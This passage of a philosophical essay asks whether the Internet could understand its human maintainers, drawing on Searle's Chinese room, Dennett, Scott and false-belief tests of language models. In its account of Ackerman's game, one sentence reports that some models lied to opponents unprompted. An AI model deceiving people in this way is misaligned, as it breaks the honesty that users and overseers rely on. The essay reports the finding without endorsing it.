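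## Would it understand the people who build and maintain it?

In "Ant Fugue", a dialogue in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, an anteater talks about his friend Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. He draws trails in damp earth with a stick, the ants follow them, and he reads her reply in the new trails they make. He is also a surgeon who treats sick colonies by removing some of their ants, which he eats. The ants panic when they smell him, but their panic rearranges the colony, which is how Aunt Hillary registers that a welcome visitor has arrived.

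Aunt Hillary, the conscious ant colony in Douglas Hofstadter's "Ant Fugue", enjoys the anteater's company but knows nothing about her ants. A technician who maintains the Internet is like the anteater if the network is only its machines, because she is outside it, though she never has a conversation with it. She is more like one of the ants if the network also includes the people who run it.

### Learning about one's own parts

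People thought, argued and wrote poetry for thousands of years without knowing they had nerve cells. Aristotle believed the brain cooled the blood. He could not have corrected this by thinking harder, because nothing about a thought reveals the cells that produce it.

In the 1880s the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal stained thin slices of animal brains with silver, examined them under a microscope and argued that they were made of separate cells. People came to accept that their own brains were too. So a mind may begin knowing nothing about its parts and still learn about them from outside, as it learns about anything else.

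The Internet has no second Internet to study, though it could compare itself with smaller networks. It also has an advantage over a brain, because its human parts write about themselves. Cable-ship technicians' shift rosters, strike ballots and complaints about the food all travel through the cables they repair. The network would understand these messages only if it acted on them, and it might never need to. Even the map of itself that Kelly hoped to find could show every cable but leave out the people who repair them.

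### Repair as a kind of weather

In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly estimated that the network used 5 per cent of the world's electricity, and acknowledged that nobody had yet made a machine that could run entirely without human help. The network therefore depends on people, but it could do so without recognising them, just as a baby relies on its mother for months before it can understand that she might be tired.

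Suppose that when an Atlantic cable breaks, traffic returns to that route after about ten days in summer and twenty in winter. A network could learn these figures and send traffic another way in the meantime. It would then have registered the repair ship's work only as a seasonal pattern. It might register a power cut as a shortage that certain actions tend to relieve. Its model would include neither the ship's crew nor the power station's engineers.

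To show that the network did represent the crew, we would need a case where the crew's plans change but the condition of the equipment does not. Suppose no cable has broken and no repair is late, but on Monday the crew votes to strike from Friday. If there has never been a strike before, and the network moves traffic off its most fragile routes on Tuesday, something in it has connected a vote with what people will do. That something might be a manager who warned her customers, so an observer would have to trace the change to its source. The observer could also check whether the network's forecasts of repair times follow the crew to a different ship, as in the test with swapped phones.

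### The man in the room

Suppose the network could also answer questions about the strike in fluent prose. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that good answers alone do not show understanding.

His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people answer that he didn't, and the program could too, because it held general information about restaurants. The question is a small test of understanding people, since the answer depends on why the man left.

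Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for passing certain symbols back out. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer would do with the same program, Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that minds must come from biological processes, which a computer can at best simulate.

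The best-known objection is the systems reply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains it, Searle has made us look at the wrong agent. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and it is the whole system that understands the story.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says a second system within the man understands it, Searle replies that the man's English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so the systems reply would give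 us no way to deny that stomachs understand things.

The first of these answers is weaker than it looks, because something inside a man can have an ability that he lacks. His immune system can distinguish two strains of flu, though he can't. The point about stomachs counts against anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding. But a defender of the systems reply can require more than information processing, such as the ability to say whether the man would have paid if the hamburger had been good, which no stomach can do. Searle would object that he has already shown that giving the right answers isn't enough. He is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands, but he has not shown that it doesn't.

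The two sides also mean different things by "understanding". If it means grasping how things depend on one another, a room that could answer questions about endless variations of the story would arguably understand the story. For Searle, understanding requires that the symbols mean something to whoever uses them. A network with cameras and delivery records has more to connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers than the man in the room does, though Searle thought camera images would only give the man more symbols.

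### When the parts already understand

The man in Searle's Chinese room understands nothing of what he is helping to do, like the delegates in Dneprov's stadium. But the members of a cable crew know what a cable is and why they want to go home, so Searle's argument gives no reason to deny that a network of people understands them. His reply that the man could memorise the whole system doesn't work here either, because anyone who took over all the crew's jobs would have to learn what the crew understands.

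But a whole does not automatically understand what its parts understand. If a Chinese speaker took Searle's place in the room, threw away the rules and answered the questions herself, the answers would be excellent, but the understanding would be hers. Schwitzgebel imagines house-sized antheads full of naked mole rats with human intelligence, and says that this would not affect his argument about consciousness. It does matter for understanding, because a clever remark might be the work of one rat, or of one of the two people in the mammoth's hump.

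An accident inquiry is a better example of a group understanding something. A metallurgist understands why the winch cracked, a doctor understands why the inspector was too tired to notice, and an accountant understands why nobody had replaced him. Their joint report explains the accident, and perhaps none of them could have explained it alone. Anyone who reads and follows the whole report understands the accident. But even if nobody does, if the company uses each part of the report to change its winches, rosters and budget, it is fair to say that the company has a kind of understanding that no member has.

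### Competence and comprehension

In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's unfinished church in Barcelona. They look remarkably alike, but Gaudí had drawings and reasons, while no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett says the termites have competence without comprehension, as does a computer that adds without any idea of what a number is. In his view, comprehension comes in degrees and is made of competences, rather than being an extra ingredient that some systems have and others lack.

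Searle would not accept this, but it suggests a practical question, which is how much a network could do with its information about a person. Take Rui, an imaginary splicer who joins broken cables on a repair ship.

If Rui finishes nine in ten cable repairs within twelve days, a network could predict "within twelve days" every time and be right 90 per cent of the time. Correctly predicting familiar behaviour like this shows hardly any understanding of Rui, because the prediction could rest entirely on the cables' repair records.

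A new situation is a harder test. Suppose the company offers the crew a bonus, for the first time, if they finish by Friday. A network that treats repairs like the weather, as something a bonus can't affect, will expect no change. If it expects a faster repair, except when the waves are too high to work, it understands something about what the work depends on. It might still model only ships and money, and not what Rui thinks, because an agent's world model only needs to cover what matters to its goals.

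We can test whether the network models Rui's thoughts by giving him a false belief. He reads on a faulty chart that the break is 40 kilometres from shore, while the network's instruments place it at 60. A network that models only the cable will predict that the ship goes to 60, but one that models Rui will predict that he goes to 40 and is puzzled when he hauls up an undamaged cable. The rule "ships go to the position on the chart" would also predict 40, so a tester should mislead him in other ways too, perhaps with a phone call or a joke that he takes seriously.

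Suppose Rui turns down overtime on Friday, and the network explains that it is his daughter's birthday. Plausible reasons are easy to produce, but a tester can check this one by asking the network what Rui would have done if the birthday had been a week later. If it still predicts that he would refuse, the birthday played no part in its prediction. People can fail this test too, even about themselves, because the reasons they give for their actions are not always the real ones.

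Using people's concepts as they do is probably the hardest test. Rui's crew think it unfair when the office makes them work through a holiday that the office staff take off, but not when a storm does, although they lose the same day either way. To use "unfair" as they do, a network would have to apply it to new cases, such as a colleague passed over for promotion, and hesitate roughly where they hesitate. It would not have to share their indignation, just as an atheist can say quite accurately what a believer counts as a sin without sharing the belief.

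A system could pass these tests in an unexpected order. For example, a chatbot may talk fluently about fairness but be unable to predict when Rui will mend the cable.

### Where Sally will look

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states *theory of mind*, and they have tested children for it with stories about false beliefs since the 1980s. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the standard version, in which Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who says Sally will look for it on the table has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true.

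Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago, but researchers disagree about the results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Michal Kosinski had forty new false-belief tasks written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis, so that no model could have seen them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still answered that the person would believe it was chocolate.

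Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose settings are public. They wrote twelve stories in sixteen versions each. For example, John puts a book in a box, and another character moves it to a basket while John is either present or away. The story ends just before the location is named, as in "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "box" and "basket". Only 14 models reliably took account of whether John had seen the move. The best model got 74.5 per cent of the stories right, compared with 82.7 per cent for people, and the average was 56.4 per cent, not much better than guessing. These models were fairly small, and each tenfold increase in size added about eight percentage points, so the results are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do.

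Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had 28 models play a game in which they had to act on what others believed. The player reads about people who move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. One of them will then have to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns their team a point. Before that, the player can pass, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask a question. Telling a teammate about a change she missed gains half a point overall, but telling her what she already knows wastes half a point.

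When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Several newer models matched people at judging what others knew and believed, but none could tell when they lacked knowledge themselves. A model whose own character had left the room while others stayed should have asked whether anything had changed, and it did so no more reliably than chance. People had no difficulty with this. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were almost perfect on every task, and some lied to opponents of their own accord.

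Ackerman had only ten human players, all recruited through AI alignment channels, so he uses them mainly to show that the game makes sense. His more interesting evidence is that extra events in the story hardly affected models that answered without reasoning, but extra changes in what somebody believed made them do worse. This is what we would expect if they were tracking beliefs and not just reacting to the length of the story.

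### What does a pass show?

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from people asking two different questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could build a robot that passes without recognising itself, by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. This would not show that people pass in the same way.

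The comparison is a reason to be cautious about a single test, but a rule as simple as the robot's would fail Ackerman's game, where the right response to the same false belief depends on whose side the person is on. Failures also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues point out that a deliberately tricky question may measure general reasoning as well as theory of mind, so a model could get it wrong for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

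We may learn more about the computation from the mistakes that people and models share than from their shared successes. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone with a false belief will look there. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether language models have the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story used the phrase "John thinks" than when it described where John looks. The effect was about as strong in people as in the models, so people may have picked it up from language too. But people were much more sensitive than any of the models to what John had seen.

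Researchers can also look inside a model. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces a model's distinction between belief and reality to how it routes information through one shared slot, and reports that the model reuses this slot for a belief about someone else's belief. Knowing the mechanism would help answer the second of Hu and colleagues' questions, but we would also need to know how people make the distinction. Psychologists disagree even about children. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), some think that toddlers can pass once the test requires little language, while others accept only tests in words.

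A system may also fail to use what it predicts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models play rock, paper, scissors for a hundred rounds against an opponent who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper earns 1 point a round, and one who chooses at random earns 0 on average. One model, Llama 2 70B, predicted its opponent's move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, yet it earned 0.97 points a round less than the best possible player, which is little better than choosing at random.

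The models in that experiment are old, and Ackerman's results suggest that newer ones are better at acting on what they infer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this "knowing-doing gap" as a problem. It also describes a role-playing test in which even strong models did worse than people, particularly when false beliefs were involved.

A network would also have difficulty keeping its own knowledge separate from a person's. *Doing Things with Words*, a 2025 study, points out that a language model usually reads the whole story, including what the character missed, and therefore calls for tests that clearly separate the model's own knowledge from the character's. The Internet's records would similarly give the network both the true position of the break and the chart that misled Rui, and it would have to remember which of them he had seen.

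### If one part passes the test

AI agents run on language models, so a network may already contain parts that can tell what Rui believes, but that doesn't show that the whole network can. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports that researchers have isolated small subnetworks within models that seem to specialise in reasoning about false beliefs. When a model correctly answers a question about such a belief, we still credit the whole model, because the rest of it uses the subnetwork's output.

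The same standard could apply to the Internet. Suppose an assistant on the repair company's server works out that Rui will look in the wrong place. If it only sends him a correction, the assistant has understood something about him. If the rest of the network also keeps traffic off the cable for an extra day because the assistant expects him to lose a day, that understanding has begun to affect the whole network.

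An experimenter could test this on a company network by changing only what the assistant is told about Rui's chart and seeing whether the routing changes. The method is similar to using the invented patient to test for knowledge, and again a change in routing would count as evidence only if it served one of the network's own goals.

### What a government sees

Governments have acted for centuries on people they understood poorly, even though many of their officials understood people well. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how states replaced complicated local arrangements with records that a distant office could use, such as maps of who owned which field and fixed surnames passed from father to son.

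One of Scott's examples is a French tax on doors and windows. The number of openings was a sign of a house's size, and an official could count them from the street. But people began to build and alter their houses to have fewer openings. The government could recover its money by charging more for each window, but according to Scott, the damage to rural people's health lasted more than a century. Before the tax, the tax office had predicted what people would pay without allowing for how they would respond.

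A local collector may have understood why a family had bricked up its window, but his understanding couldn't reach the ministry through a form with space only for a number. An AI agent that understood Rui could be in the same position if it passed on only an expected repair time.

Scott's example of a work-to-rule strike is even closer to the case of maintainers. Paris taxi drivers sometimes put pressure on the authorities by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought the streets to a standstill. Traffic had depended on the drivers' judgement about when to bend the rules, and the regulations did not describe that judgement. A network that learned about its technicians from their written procedures might likewise be unaware of the judgement that kept it running.

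The Internet's records are far more detailed than a tax register, and a network could learn from people's private messages as well as from forms. This weakens the comparison with a state, but a large archive still contains mostly what somebody had a reason to write down. Technicians, for example, rarely record that they kicked a cabinet to make it start. An organisation can still be useful to people it understands poorly. Scott grants that a state needs simplified records to do some good things, such as controlling an epidemic, and a network could keep hospitals online without knowing what it is like to be ill.

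### Could we understand it?

The same tests apply to our understanding of the network. We could learn to predict the daily swing in traffic from a graph, then see whether our predictions still held after a new ban or a broken cable. We could also give the network a false belief by changing its records to show a broken cable as working. If we could predict where it would then send traffic, we would have some grasp of how it represented its surroundings.

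Its reasons would be harder to find, since keeping traffic level might be only a means to something else. Its concepts might be even harder to find. The network might respond in the same way to a bank holiday, a solar storm and a rumour about a footballer, because all three affected traffic in some way that people have no word for. We could name that effect and learn to spot new examples, as doctors learn to recognise a syndrome before they know its cause, but grouping such events together might never seem natural to us.

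If its thoughts were also as slow as Kelly suggested, we might not detect them at all. A technician who mends one cable sees very little of the whole, like an ant in Aunt Hillary. Unlike an ant, she can keep records for years, compare them with those of technicians elsewhere and leave them to her successors. Astronomers have used such records to describe changes that take far longer than a human life, though they knew which stars to watch.
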